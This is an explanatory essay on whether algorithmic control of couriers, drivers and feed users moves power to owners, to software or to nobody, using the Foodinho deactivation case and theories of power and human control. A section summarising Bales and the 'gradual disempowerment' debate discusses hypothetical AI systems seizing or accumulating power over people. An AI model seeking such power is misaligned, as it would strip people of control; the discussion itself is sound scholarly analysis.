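# Does algorithmic control shift power to AI, or from some people to others?

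## The dispute and the systems it is about

Algorithmic control is the use of software to decide what people see, earn, pay or may do, with little or no human judgment in each case. Social networks use it to order their feeds, delivery and ride-hailing companies to hand out work and close accounts, and online shops to rank goods and set prices. Hardly anyone in the debate denies that workers and consumers have lost some power over their affairs as such software has spread. The dispute is over whether that power has passed to the platforms' owners, to machines that no one properly controls any more, or to nobody.

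### One closed account

Sebastian Galassi died after a road accident in Florence on 1 October 2022, while making a delivery for Foodinho, the Italian company of the delivery group Glovo. Two days later, a message sent to his account said that Glovo had deactivated the account because he had not complied with its terms and conditions. The press reported the message, and Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry. The resulting decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), reconstructs how the message came to be sent.

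On the evening of 2 October, Foodinho's head of external relations received a news agency report of a rider's death. At 9:01 the next morning, the manager of the operations team told an operator to handle it like earlier cases, by setting the account to "disabled" and leaving a note. The operator did this by hand. The platform required a reason from a fixed list that did not include death, so the operator picked "other". The platform then sent its standard e-mail, as it did after every change in a courier's status, whatever the reason. The operator told inspectors that they did not know how the automatic e-mail worked, because Glovo's Spanish parent company managed it.

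Foodinho blamed human error, while the Garante blamed the configuration of the system but still held Foodinho liable. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* reports the fine, which also covered many other violations. On one reading, people did all of this, since a manager gave an order, an employee carried it out, and somebody had earlier set up a platform that gave every courier the same explanation. On another, no person ever accused Galassi, because the accusation came from a rule triggered by a status change, and the employee who set it off did not know the procedure.

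Foodinho defended itself partly by pointing to its scale: it had signed up 120,857 couriers since 2016 and considered some standard messaging unavoidable. In 2022 alone it recorded 6,369 deactivated accounts and 53,861 blocked ones. A company with that many cases has to employ a lot of reviewers or leave most of the reviewing to software, and most of the platforms in this dispute have chosen software.

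### How a ranking system works

A ranking system scores items for each user and shows the highest-scoring ones first. Large social feeds generally do this in three steps, and the ranking code published by the social network X follows the same outline.

First the system gathers candidates. A network may hold many millions of posts, far too many to score whenever someone opens the app, so quick and cheap methods pick out a few hundred or a few thousand, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows or posts that similar users liked. Then a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this particular user is to like each candidate, reply to it, share it or hide it. AFP's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) lists some of the raw material for these estimates: what people have posted or interacted with, and facts such as their age, job, location and marital status. In the last step the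 system multiplies each estimate by a weight, which is a number that sets how much one predicted action counts, adds up the results and sorts the posts:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

An invented example shows how the weights affect the ranking. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. Post A has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. Post B, which is more provocative, has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 and ranks first. If someone cuts the weight of a reply to 2, A scores 0.22 and B scores 0.13, so A ranks first.

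So whoever sets the weights can rearrange what everybody sees without changing any posts. But the model learns the probabilities from data, and an engineer can check how accurate they are on average without being able to explain why one post got 4% and another 1%. Each side of the dispute can therefore cite part of the same formula.

### How algorithmic management works

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, price and monitor work, and to reward and punish the workers. Glovo's Italian operation, as the inspectors found it in 2022 and 2023, is an unusually well-documented example.

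*Assignment* had two stages. Couriers booked shifts through the app when the calendar opened at 4 p.m. on Mondays and Thursdays, and those with a higher "excellence score" could book first. The Garante found that some shifts filled up every day in Rome and Milan, so a low score could mean less work, although Foodinho maintained that couriers were free to choose when they worked. Within a shift, another algorithm matched couriers to orders using each courier's vehicle, location and phone battery level, and the distances to the pick-up and delivery points.

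The excellence score covered the last 28 days on which the courier used the platform, with recent days counting for more. It had four components, and their weights differed from city to city. In Florence the number of orders delivered made up 45%, customer ratings 33%, work during high-demand hours (usually Saturday and Sunday dinner) 17%, and booked shifts that the courier missed 5%. The system also rescaled every component against the rest of the city's couriers:

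rescaled value = 5 × (courier's value − lowest in the city) ÷ (highest − lowest)

If the lowest-scoring courier in town has a 4 and the highest-scoring has a 5, a courier with a 4.2 ends up with 1 out of 5. A courier's result can therefore fall because a colleague did better, even if their own work hasn't changed.

Such platforms usually calculate pay from distance, time and current demand. Foodinho told the inspectors that it needed couriers' location records to work out their earnings correctly. It also notified couriers that they might earn more, or get a bonus, by booking a shift on a given day. It could withdraw what it called the "guarantee" on a shift when orders went to someone else.

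Customers did the *rating*, giving couriers a thumbs up or down. Couriers could see their ratings but could not connect them to a customer or an order, and their only remedy was a general complaint to a support team. The Garante thought this made it at least extremely difficult to contest a bad rating.

*Account closure* took two forms, blocking and deactivation. The platform blocked accounts automatically when it detected one of several set conditions, such as an expired document or too much undeposited cash, and staff lifted the block once the courier had fixed the problem. Deactivation was normally permanent. A courier suspected of fraud got an e-mail, lost access at once and had six days to answer. Foodinho insisted that people made the final decision, but the Garante was not satisfied that their involvement was always meaningful.

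Uber's practice in Europe between 2018 and 2022 comes closer to a pure case of software closing accounts. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company nearly €825 million over it. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that received the drivers' original complaint, no human took part in deactivations for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Uber disputes this and has appealed the fine. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

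### The people involved

Five kinds of people recur in these cases. Owners, here, are the shareholders and top executives who can order a platform's systems to be changed or shut down. Managers run some part of the business from day to day, and engineers build and maintain the software. Workers take jobs through the platform, while users read the feed or order the meal. Their typical positions look roughly like this:

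| | What they see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Revenue, growth, costs, the scandals that reach the top | The system's goals and budget, and whether it runs at all |
| Manager | Dashboards, targets, individual accounts | Some settings, exceptions in single cases |
| Engineer | Code, weights, logs, results of experiments | Code and weights, usually with someone's approval |
| Worker | Their own score, the jobs on offer, standard messages | Their own conduct; they can complain or leave |
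| User | The feed, the price, the courier on the map | Their clicks, ratings and settings; they can leave |

In real companies, control can be divided. Foodinho managed the Italian couriers, but its parent owned and ran the platform, so Foodinho's staff worked with menus and messages that other people had designed. In July 2023 the inspectors found a second score in the data, labelled "rating", and the company's representatives did not know what it meant. It was left over from a business model that Glovo did not use in Italy, and since 2021 the platform had given every Italian courier the same 4.5. The score seemed harmless, but the firm legally responsible for the couriers' data learned of it only through the inspection. Staff at outside call centres also closed accounts, and Foodinho could not show that it had given them instructions for doing so.

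Workers see least of all, and sometimes cannot find out whether a person or a program turned them away. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a black courier for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire, lost his account in 2021 after the app's facial-recognition checks. The company said it had acted on "continued mismatches" after "careful consideration", according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*. Manjang claimed that no humans had been involved in his checks, according to Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles drivers biometric ID verification discrimination case*. Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias* summarises Uber's defence, which was that human error caused the failed check and that the suspension followed "unusual activity" on the account. The two sides settled out of court, leaving open whether a person or a program was responsible. Manjang got his account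 back, but Personnel Today reported that Uber Eats never fully explained to him how.

### Three readings

The *owner-power reading* is the view that present algorithmic control moves power from workers and consumers to owners, who use the software as a tool. On this reading, the message to Galassi resulted from cost-cutting. The company saves money by sending standard messages, and couriers and their families suffer from the mistakes. Supporters of this reading would note that Foodinho could change its systems once it had a reason to. After the Garante notified it of the alleged violations, it removed the idle 4.5 rating and deleted "bad rating" from the list of possible grounds for closing an account.

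The *loss-of-control reading* is the view that present algorithmic control already shows humans, including owners, losing the ability to steer their systems. The main evidence for it is that the operator did not know about the e-mail and the company could not explain its own database. This evidence is suggestive, but it concerns only an operator and a subsidiary. To support the full claim, it would also have to show that people at the parent company, who could have rewritten the message, were equally unaware or unable to act.

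According to the *no-one-in-charge reading*, no agent gains the power that workers and consumers lose, because competition and metrics determine what owners and software do. An executive might fully understand the closure system and dislike it, yet keep it because a rival without human reviewers can deliver the same meal for less. This differs from the loss-of-control reading because better knowledge of the software would not help that executive.

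Each of the three readings can be right about a different system, or about different people in the same company. On all three, the courier has lost something.

The argument became sharper in January 2025, when Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, discussed both the familiar worry that AI will concentrate power among a few people and the less familiar worry that people will hand a great deal of power to AI systems. They use the term "gradual disempowerment" for the hypothesis that humanity could lose influence step by step, as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, without any AI seizing power. The AI researcher Tom Davidson replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the most convincing versions of this story either end in power concentration, with a small group of humans in control at everyone else's expense, or rest on misalignment,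 in which AI systems pursue something other than what the people they are meant to serve want. Their exchange is mostly about the future. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that people had so far delegated only a small share of economic choices to algorithms for recommendation, trading and logistics, so the loss-of-control reading goes further than they did by making a claim about the present.

### Why it matters who is right

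If owners have gained what workers lost, the remedy is to redistribute power among people. Privacy International's *Time to deliver answers*, an open letter from twelve organisations to three delivery companies, asks for something like this. It calls for a public register of the algorithms that manage workers, and for every decision to come with the main reasons for it and an explanation of how to challenge it. New York has gone further with a law against groundless account closures. Amazon, Uber and Instacart are suing to stop the law, according to Dobler (2026) in *Amazon, Uber und Instacart klagen gegen New Yorks Schutz vor grundlosen Kontosperren*. The lawsuit is some indication that they think they have something to lose.

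If people at the top are also losing control, the remedy is to restore it through testing, monitoring and a working off switch. Foodinho, Glovo's Italian business, had to do some of this with its facial-recognition checks. A bug closed the app during a check, the system recorded a failed attempt, and couriers risked being blocked through no fault of their own. Foodinho stopped the checks in July 2022. It resumed them in February 2023 for 3% of active couriers, and by mid-March the test covered about a third.

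A remedy for one problem can leave the other in place. The facial-recognition repair spared couriers some wrongful blocks, but it gave them no new way to contest one and left the company with a more reliable tool. A right to an explanation is little use if nobody at the company can give a true one. If competition determines the outcome, neither remedy will last at a firm that adopts it alone, because its rivals avoid the cost, so a rule would have to bind all the firms at once.

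## What power is, and whether a computer system can hold it

Anyone who claims that power has moved needs to say what power is and what can have it. *Power to* is the ability to get things done, such as earning a living or reaching an audience. *Power over* is the ability to change another's prospects, options or beliefs. A courier who buys a faster bicycle gains *power to* but not *power over*. An executive who cuts couriers' pay per kilometre exercises *power over* every courier on the platform.

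### Power over as a difference in probabilities

The classic definition of power over dates from 1957. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, compared two people giving orders to traffic. One stands on a street corner and commands all drivers to keep to the right, which they were doing anyway. The other is a policeman who sends cars left or right at a junction where most of them would have gone straight on. Only the policeman has power over the drivers, because only he gets them to do something they would not otherwise do. Dahl expressed the idea as a subtraction:

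A's power over B = (probability that B does x if A acts) − (probability that B does x if A does not act)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a student will read a certain book over the holidays. If a polite request from the lecturer leaves the chance at 1%, the request gives the lecturer no power. If a threat to fail the student raises the chance to 99%, the lecturer's power is 0.98. Power can also be negative, as when a father's requests to mow the lawn reliably lead his son to go swimming instead.

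The formula is easy to apply to a delivery app. Foodinho sent couriers notices saying that they might earn more by booking a particular shift. If 20% of them would have booked it anyway and 50% book it after the notice (invented figures), the notice makes a difference of 0.3. It is harder to say whose power that is. Dahl imagined a corporation whose president announces policies that the top officials always obey. An investigator then finds that every one of those policies came from the head of sales. The person who gives an order may therefore not hold the power, so one has to trace the order to its source. On a platform, that means tracing the notice to some code, then to the people who wrote or approved the code, and sometimes to a model that selected couriers using past data. Dahl's definition doesn't cover that last step, because he limited it to relations among people to keep the problem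 manageable.

He also warned against adding up different kinds of power. He could get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying their parking time. He saw only arbitrary ways to decide which of them had more power.

In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar distinguishes three dimensions of power. Its *degree* is how much A can do to B, its *scope* is how much of B's life A can affect, and its *concentration* depends on how many people A has power over. Software can increase all three. A lender that can remotely disable a car after one missed payment has a greater degree of power over the borrower than one that has to send debt collectors, because the penalty is nearly certain. A feed that shifts each voter's opinion by a fraction of a per cent has very little power over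 any one voter, but could decide an election in an evenly divided country.

### Agents and structures

People can also end up with worse prospects without anyone deciding this. Social structures, which are lasting networks of roles, incentives and norms, make certain outcomes more likely for certain kinds of people. Lazar concedes that this could also be called power. He reserves the word for agents because other concepts, such as distributive justice, can describe how structures affect people's opportunities, but no other concept describes the hold one agent has over another. Structures still matter on his account because they often determine which agents have power over which.

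Other philosophers think this leaves something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes the "labor republicans", critics of industrial capitalism who pointed out that a worker without land or tools has to find a boss. Until they find one, no particular person has power over them, but they are still not free to do without a boss. If that is a loss of freedom, no individual's power explains it. The usual reply is that structures only help agents to dominate others.

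This choice of words matters a good deal for the no-one-in-charge reading. Competition affects people but does not hold power over them in Lazar's terms, while in the labor republicans' terms it can dominate them in its own right. The choice makes no difference to the situation of a courier who cannot refuse bad terms.

### Lazar's test

Lazar starts from what a system does. If an automated system makes a change that would count as an exercise of power if a person made it, such as closing an account, then it at least looks like power, and the question is whose power it is.

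If the system only applies rules that people have programmed into it, it may be only a tool through which the people who put it in place hold power over those subject to it. More generally, the people who design or deploy a system hold the power if they have effective control over it, meaning that they can set its goals, notice what it does, and change or stop it in time without giving up too much. But if the system's behaviour comes from its own learning, and it works at a speed and scale beyond its makers' and users' effective control, the system may itself exercise power.

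Lazar reduces this to three conditions. If A can substantially affect B, can do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control, then A very likely has power over B. He adds that the conditions for moral agency or consciousness are quite different. A system could therefore meet Lazar's three conditions without deserving any blame for what it does.

Glovo deactivated Sebastian Galassi's account two days after his death, and most of that case is easy to classify. A programmed rule sent the standard e-mail, so whoever could change the rule held the power. A social media feed is harder to classify because it relies on probabilities that a model has learned from data. Still, Lazar's example of concentrated power is Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk deciding that Facebook or Twitter should adjust its feed algorithm. So an owner doesn't lose power when a system learns from data, as long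 as the owner can still redirect the result.

He also thinks that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users. That is hard to reconcile with his test, since the companies behind them can retrain or withdraw them, and he describes how companies use such models to govern what users may do. Perhaps the answer depends on whether one is asking about a particular reply, which nobody at the company controls, or about the product as a whole, since the company does control whether it exists and roughly how it behaves.

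*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) rejects the idea that AI systems have agency. On its account, an agent needs intentions of its own, an internal representation of the situation, alternative courses of action, a moment of conscious decision, and ultimately responsibility. AI systems get their aims from outside, and manufacturers and operators modify them when they fail to serve their purpose. Lazar never required consciousness, so that condition does not affect Lazar's position, but the point about modification does, because operators who reliably correct their systems have effective control over them. Whether operators do this reliably is a factual question that would have to be settled for each system.

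At the other extreme, *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that some AI systems already wield power as actors in society, partly because organisations come to depend on them. After an organisation installs a hiring or routing system, it redesigns its procedures around the outputs, staff become expert in working with the system, and other software comes to rely on it. The system then has a lasting institutional role and is no longer a replaceable tool. This argument seems to apply too widely. A hospital depends at least as heavily on its electricity supply, but nobody thinks the wiring has power over the patients. Dependence does make a system harder to switch off, which weakens the owners' effective control. It can therefore help to satisfy one of Lazar's conditions, but not the others.

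### Muldoon and Raekstad's argument

James Muldoon and Paul Raekstad argue that bosses have the power even when no human gives the orders. Their argument uses the idea of *domination*, which means being subject to a power to interfere that one cannot control. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) gives a milder modern example, in which a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't spoil the surprise. He changes his behavior because an advertisement might interfere with him, even though none has yet.

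The argument of Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, runs roughly as follows:

1. One party dominates another exactly when it is able to interfere in the other's choices and the other has no control over the interference. Attaching a penalty to an option counts as interference. If turning down a delivery means worse offers later, the courier can no longer simply turn it down.
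2. Domination is *algorithmic* when an algorithm directly determines, at least in part, how the dominating power operates. "Directly" means that instructions can reach the worker without a human in between to interpret them or decide anything.
3. The power in question belongs to the firm. Law and property entitle it to control information, assign tasks, and reward or punish performance. It used to delegate these powers to individual managers, and now delegates them to a mixture of software and human overseers.
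4. Owners and managers exercise the firm's power together, as a *group agent*, meaning an organised body that can form intentions and act on them. Students who merely all dislike their professor are not a group agent, but they become one if they agree to drive the professor out.
5. If software came to need no human intervention at all, the bosses would still be the ones who dominate, because they choose to introduce the system and continue to sustain it.

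So the software changes how bosses exercise power and gives them more of it, but gains none itself. Muldoon and Raekstad support this by comparing ordinary firms with CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery co-operatives. CoopCycle's software also matches couriers to orders and calculates routes, but the workers own the business and can decide together what the software should optimise for. If dispatch software need not dominate workers who control it, the domination in ordinary firms must come from who controls the software. The comparison mostly shows what is possible, since Muldoon and Raekstad do not measure how free co-operative couriers are, and they admit that competition may push co-operatives to copy their rivals.

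Muldoon and Raekstad's argument depends heavily on treating owners and managers as a group agent, which they say co-ordinates through shared beliefs and joint intentions. The operator who disabled Galassi's account without understanding the automatic e-mail does not refute this, since a firm can have a policy that not every employee knows about. But such gaps mean that "the bosses have the power" could be true of a firm where few individual bosses could say what the system does. Muldoon and Raekstad also count managers as "bosses", though managers may have much less say than shareholders and top executives.

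Hamilton reports a more optimistic argument from the same tradition, in which Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram conclude that algorithms cannot dominate anyone because they have no will. Replacing officials with algorithms might therefore make people freer, since it removes officials' personal discretion and the effects of their hunger or bad moods. But Sparks and Jayaram add that people subject to an algorithm, such as a bank's loan applicants, need enough influence to challenge its decisions, or it may just pass on its creators' will. Foodinho's couriers could not connect a bad rating to any customer or order, so they were far from having that influence.

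### The lawgiver who dies

A thought experiment in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination* (Blunt 2015) challenges both Lazar's test and Muldoon and Raekstad's argument. A lawgiver imposes apartheid on a society and promptly dies. Automata enforce his laws impartially, and nobody can reprogram them. The privileged group benefits but cannot influence the laws, so it does not dominate the others. In Blunt's view, the automata do not dominate anyone either, because they have no will of their own, and the lawgiver cannot because he is dead. Blunt tentatively suggested that this may be "pure" domination by a system, but he thought the case too remote to be a pressing concern.

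The lawgiver's society differs from an example by the political theorist Frank Lovett, which Blunt also discusses. In Lovett's example, the slave-owners on an island decide one night that slavery is wrong and sail away for good without repealing the slavery law. Lovett says that the slaves are no longer dominated, since nobody is left who could interfere with them. In the lawgiver's society, the automata can still interfere with people.

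Lazar's test gives no clear holder of power here. The automata affect people's lives and nobody controls them, but they only carry out fixed rules and cannot do otherwise. That would normally make them a tool, but the man whose tool they were is dead. They seem more like a social structure, which harms people without anyone holding power over them. Muldoon and Raekstad accept the case as algorithmic domination and stay neutral on whether only agents can dominate. Their argument about bosses does not apply here, because the man is dead and can no longer sustain anything.

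Suppose that the lawgiver is alive but cannot stop the automata. If he changes his mind and orders them to let everyone into the universities, they are just as likely to turn a given applicant away as if he had said nothing, so by Dahl's subtraction his power is zero. He is still to blame for building them. Muldoon and Raekstad call the bosses' decision to introduce and sustain a system the "morally relevant moment". Having introduced a system is a good reason to hold someone responsible, but only the ability to stop sustaining it shows that they have power now.

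Suppose the lawgiver can stop the automata, but only by ruining himself. He then lacks effective control, because he could not bear the loss, but he can still have power. A slave-owner whose whole fortune consists of slaves plainly has power over them, even though freeing them would ruin him. But if the lawgiver's ruin would achieve nothing, say because a successor would restart the automata the next morning, his power would again be close to zero, since his sacrifice would make no difference to anyone else. An executive who blames competition therefore has to show that workers or users would end up with the same treatment anyway, not just that a kinder system would cost the company a lot of money.

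Suppose the lawgiver tells the automata only to keep order, and they learn from experience whom to exclude. If he can see what they are doing and halt them easily, they remain his tool on both accounts, even though he couldn't have predicted any single decision. If he can't, they come about as close to meeting Lazar's conditions as a machine without a mind could. The doubtful condition is the ability to do otherwise. The automata would have treated a different applicant differently, but a thermostat also responds differently to a different temperature. If that is enough, the condition excludes almost nothing. Otherwise, we need an account of what else a machine must have. Muldoon and Raekstad would presumably still point to whoever installed the automata, but if nobody can stop the automata, no boss sustains them by choice.

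The two positions therefore agree that owners hold the power when they can notice what a system does and stop it without unacceptable losses. They disagree about cases where nobody can do this, and Lazar's own answer there is only "perhaps".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that workers may be living under something like mastery without a human master when "algo-bosses" assign their workloads and cut their hours for missing the software's own targets. It refers readers to Blunt's automata. The suggestion seems premature for the cases described so far. Foodinho suspended its facial-recognition checks for about seven months when they were going wrong, which a company in the lawgiver's position could not have done.

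### Whether one side's loss is another side's gain

Power that one person loses does not have to go to someone else, as money does in a bank transfer, although words like "shifted" and "transferred" suggest that it does. When an app replaces a shift manager, couriers lose the chance to talk their way out of a bad assignment, and the manager loses the chance to make an exception for them. The owners may gain closer control of the workforce, but nobody gains the ability to bargain that the couriers lost.

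The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, examines the same ambiguity in arguments about future AI systems that seize power. He distinguishes domination, which he defines as illegitimate power over someone, from "power to". Domination always comes at someone else's expense, but "power to" does not. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer gets rich and can do more, and so can the patients. The usual case for expecting AI to seek power concerns "power to", since things like money and technology are useful for almost any goal. Bales therefore rejects the argument that humans will lose power because AI will gain it, since that argument confuses the two kinds of power.

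He also avoids calling power "zero-sum". For that term to apply, one side would have to gain the same thing the other loses, and both would have to be measurable on a common scale. The courier loses the ability to bargain and the owner gains tighter control, which are different things with no common scale.

Bales offers two other reasons the conclusion could still be true. AI systems might acquire power over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. This would happen most easily in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, where the systems are strong enough to control humans but still weak enough to need or fear them. Even then, they might do better by trading than by using force. Or they might gain power to act by taking something people need, such as land or energy, which they could do without controlling anyone.

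Besides domination, Bales describes two other losses people could suffer. In *incapacitation*, people can no longer build decent lives for themselves. In *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. Disenfranchisement could happen without incapacitation. For example, if AI systems ran the rest of the galaxy and left the Earth to us, people might live well but have almost no say in how civilisation as a whole developed. Bales concludes that the radical outcomes depend on strong assumptions, especially about systems with goals of almost unlimited reach, and that the matter is unsettled.

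His subject is machines that actively seek power, which the ranking and dispatch systems in the present dispute have not been shown to do. But the logic carries over. A system that has become more capable has not necessarily taken power from anyone, and workers who have lost power have not necessarily lost it to the software, or even to the owners. An owner can also lose control without the software gaining any power, much as a driver can lose control of a skidding car. The three readings fill in the two sides of the account differently:

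| Reading | Who loses | Who gains power over others |
|---|---|---|
| Owner-power | Workers and consumers | Owners, with the software as their tool |
| Loss-of-control | Workers and consumers, and owners as their ability to steer declines | Perhaps the software, if it meets Lazar's conditions; otherwise nobody |
| No-one-in-charge | Workers and consumers; owners may keep their profits but have little real choice | Nobody |

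## What counts as human control over an automated decision

Lazar's test for who holds power depends on whether anyone has effective control of a system. Effective control consists of several abilities, and people often have some without the others.

### Five abilities

*Setting the goal* means deciding what the system should achieve. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of a program that learns to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It sorts new pictures correctly, but only by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. Whoever trained it chose the right goal but would still be surprised when it called a husky in the snow a wolf.

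*Predicting behaviour* means knowing roughly what the system will do in a given situation. A courier who knows that an expired document blocks the account can predict the block, but has no say in the rule. Prediction matters most where nobody can undo the damage, and an owner who can notice and reverse mistakes quickly has little need to predict them.

*Noticing departures* means seeing that the system is no longer doing what people want. This isn't much use on its own. A pilot may see another aircraft approaching but be unable to override the cockpit system and steer away.

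The ability to correct or override a decision in time is useless to someone who hasn't noticed anything wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), volunteers could edit a coding agent's work as much as they liked, but they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden faults.

*Being able to manage without the system* is another, separate form of control. A delivery company might let its staff reassign any order by hand and still be unable to get through a Saturday evening without its dispatch software. Foodinho, by contrast, managed without its facial-recognition checks for about seven months.

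### Tracking and tracing

The best-known philosophical account of human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that the use of force should remain under "meaningful human control", but they had no detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply one. They thought that having a person "in the loop" was not enough, since that person might only press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

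Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see an excellent reason to go out and help somebody in the street, but the phobia stops them from acting on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended both parts of the theory from a single mind to an arrangement of people and machines.

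Their first condition is *tracking*. The system's behaviour has to vary with the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and with the facts that bear on those reasons. They took the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would have believed something else had the facts been different. In simplified form, a system tracks a reason when both of these hold:

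1. If the reason applied, the system would act on it.
2. If the reason did not apply, the system would act differently.

The wolf detector breaks the second rule, because it would give the same answer for a husky standing in snow. A system that works with probabilities can still pass if it is reliable enough for its purpose.

The e-mail to Sebastian Galassi's account fails in the same way, because it would have been identical whether he had died or broken the rules.

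The other condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Philosophers often explain tracing with the example of a drunk driver, who cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. With automated systems, the person responsible may be a designer or an inspector.

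The same person must understand the system's abilities and limits and recognize their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the condition, because no one person has both kinds of understanding. Foodinho's operator did not know how the automatic e-mail worked, so he or she didn't meet it either, though somebody at the Spanish parent company may have.

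The account deliberately leaves open whose reasons a system has to track, as long as they are human. A system can therefore be under meaningful control and still serve bad ends. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under control. By the same logic, software that cheaply closes couriers' accounts could track its owner's reasons very well without tracking the couriers' reasons at all.

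*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal reasons, such as an intention to brake now, and more distant and general ones. A system can respond perfectly to the first kind and not at all to the second. Foodinho's platform responded to the operator's intention to disable Galassi's account, but not to the reason behind it.

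The same work reports an argument that, to be under human control, a system must track the reasons people *ought* to act on, not just the reasons they do act on. This is a sensible standard for designers, but in this dispute it would make the loss-of-control reading correct by definition. If an owner greedily but competently used software to exploit couriers, the software would count as out of control. It is better to ask whose reasons the system actually follows, and to judge those reasons separately.

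### Ashby's law

Tracking and tracing say little about how much a controller must be able to do. The British psychiatrist and cyberneticist Ross Ashby addressed this in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), cybernetics being the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to his "law of requisite variety", a controller who wants to keep an outcome steady needs as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different treatment. In its simplest form:

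number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Suppose that account closures can go wrong in twelve ways, such as a false face match, a stolen phone or a death, and that no remedy produces the same result for any two of them. A reviewer with twelve remedies can resolve every case properly, but a reviewer with only three will produce at least four different outcomes, at most one of which can be the intended one.

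A reviewer who has enough possible responses controls the decision only if they also know which problem has come up and their choice of response changes the result. A longer list of reasons would not have helped Foodinho's operator, for example, because the e-mail was the same whichever reason the operator chose.

An overstretched controller can reduce the number of disturbances or try to control fewer outcomes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest the first when they propose separate lanes for automated cars, so that a car that handles cyclists badly never meets one. As an example of the second, an owner who only wants to keep fraud losses below a certain sum may need to adjust only the level of suspicion at which the software closes an account. Treating every courier fairly takes far more responses. So software that is easy to control for the owner's purpose can be nearly impossible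 to control for the couriers'.

### Approving, supervising and designing

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a paper on recruiting, sets out the usual terms. A human *in the loop* influences every decision. A human *on the loop* monitors the system and steps in when necessary, as people do with industrial robots. When the human is *out of the loop*, the system runs by itself, which may be the best arrangement where people lack the expertise, local knowledge or reaction time to help. People then influence the system only by designing it or later changing it.

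Delivery and ride-hailing firms have used all three arrangements. By the company's own account, Foodinho's staff were in the loop for permanent deactivations. They were closer to being on the loop for automatic blocks. If the Dutch regulator is right, Uber had nobody in the loop for deactivations over suspected fraud or low ratings.

Forms of human control are hard to rank from most to least, because scholars disagree about whether a controller must be close to the action. In the weapons debate, Peter Asaro and others insisted that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda replied that commanders can keep control without this if they follow proper procedures when they choose and deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a controller need not be close to the action, but doubt that current procedures ensure that commanders understand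 such weapons well enough.

The five abilities suggest that Roorda was right about the principle. An engineer who tests a closure system thoroughly, samples its results and can withdraw it has most of them. A clerk who approves every closure may have only the ability to override a closure, and may rarely know when to do so.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Many laws and company policies rely on a human reviewer. Ben Green, a University of Michigan professor who works on algorithmic fairness, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He found that people mostly cannot do the overseeing these policies expect, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable by promising that somebody will catch the errors. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the front-line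 reviewer. Green would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit both claims to public review.

Part of his case rests on *automation bias*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The report adds that the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result.

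*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,784 people on a dull but realistic task. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, along with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted. They spent about 55 seconds on each table on average, and did not spend longer when the suggested figure was wrong.

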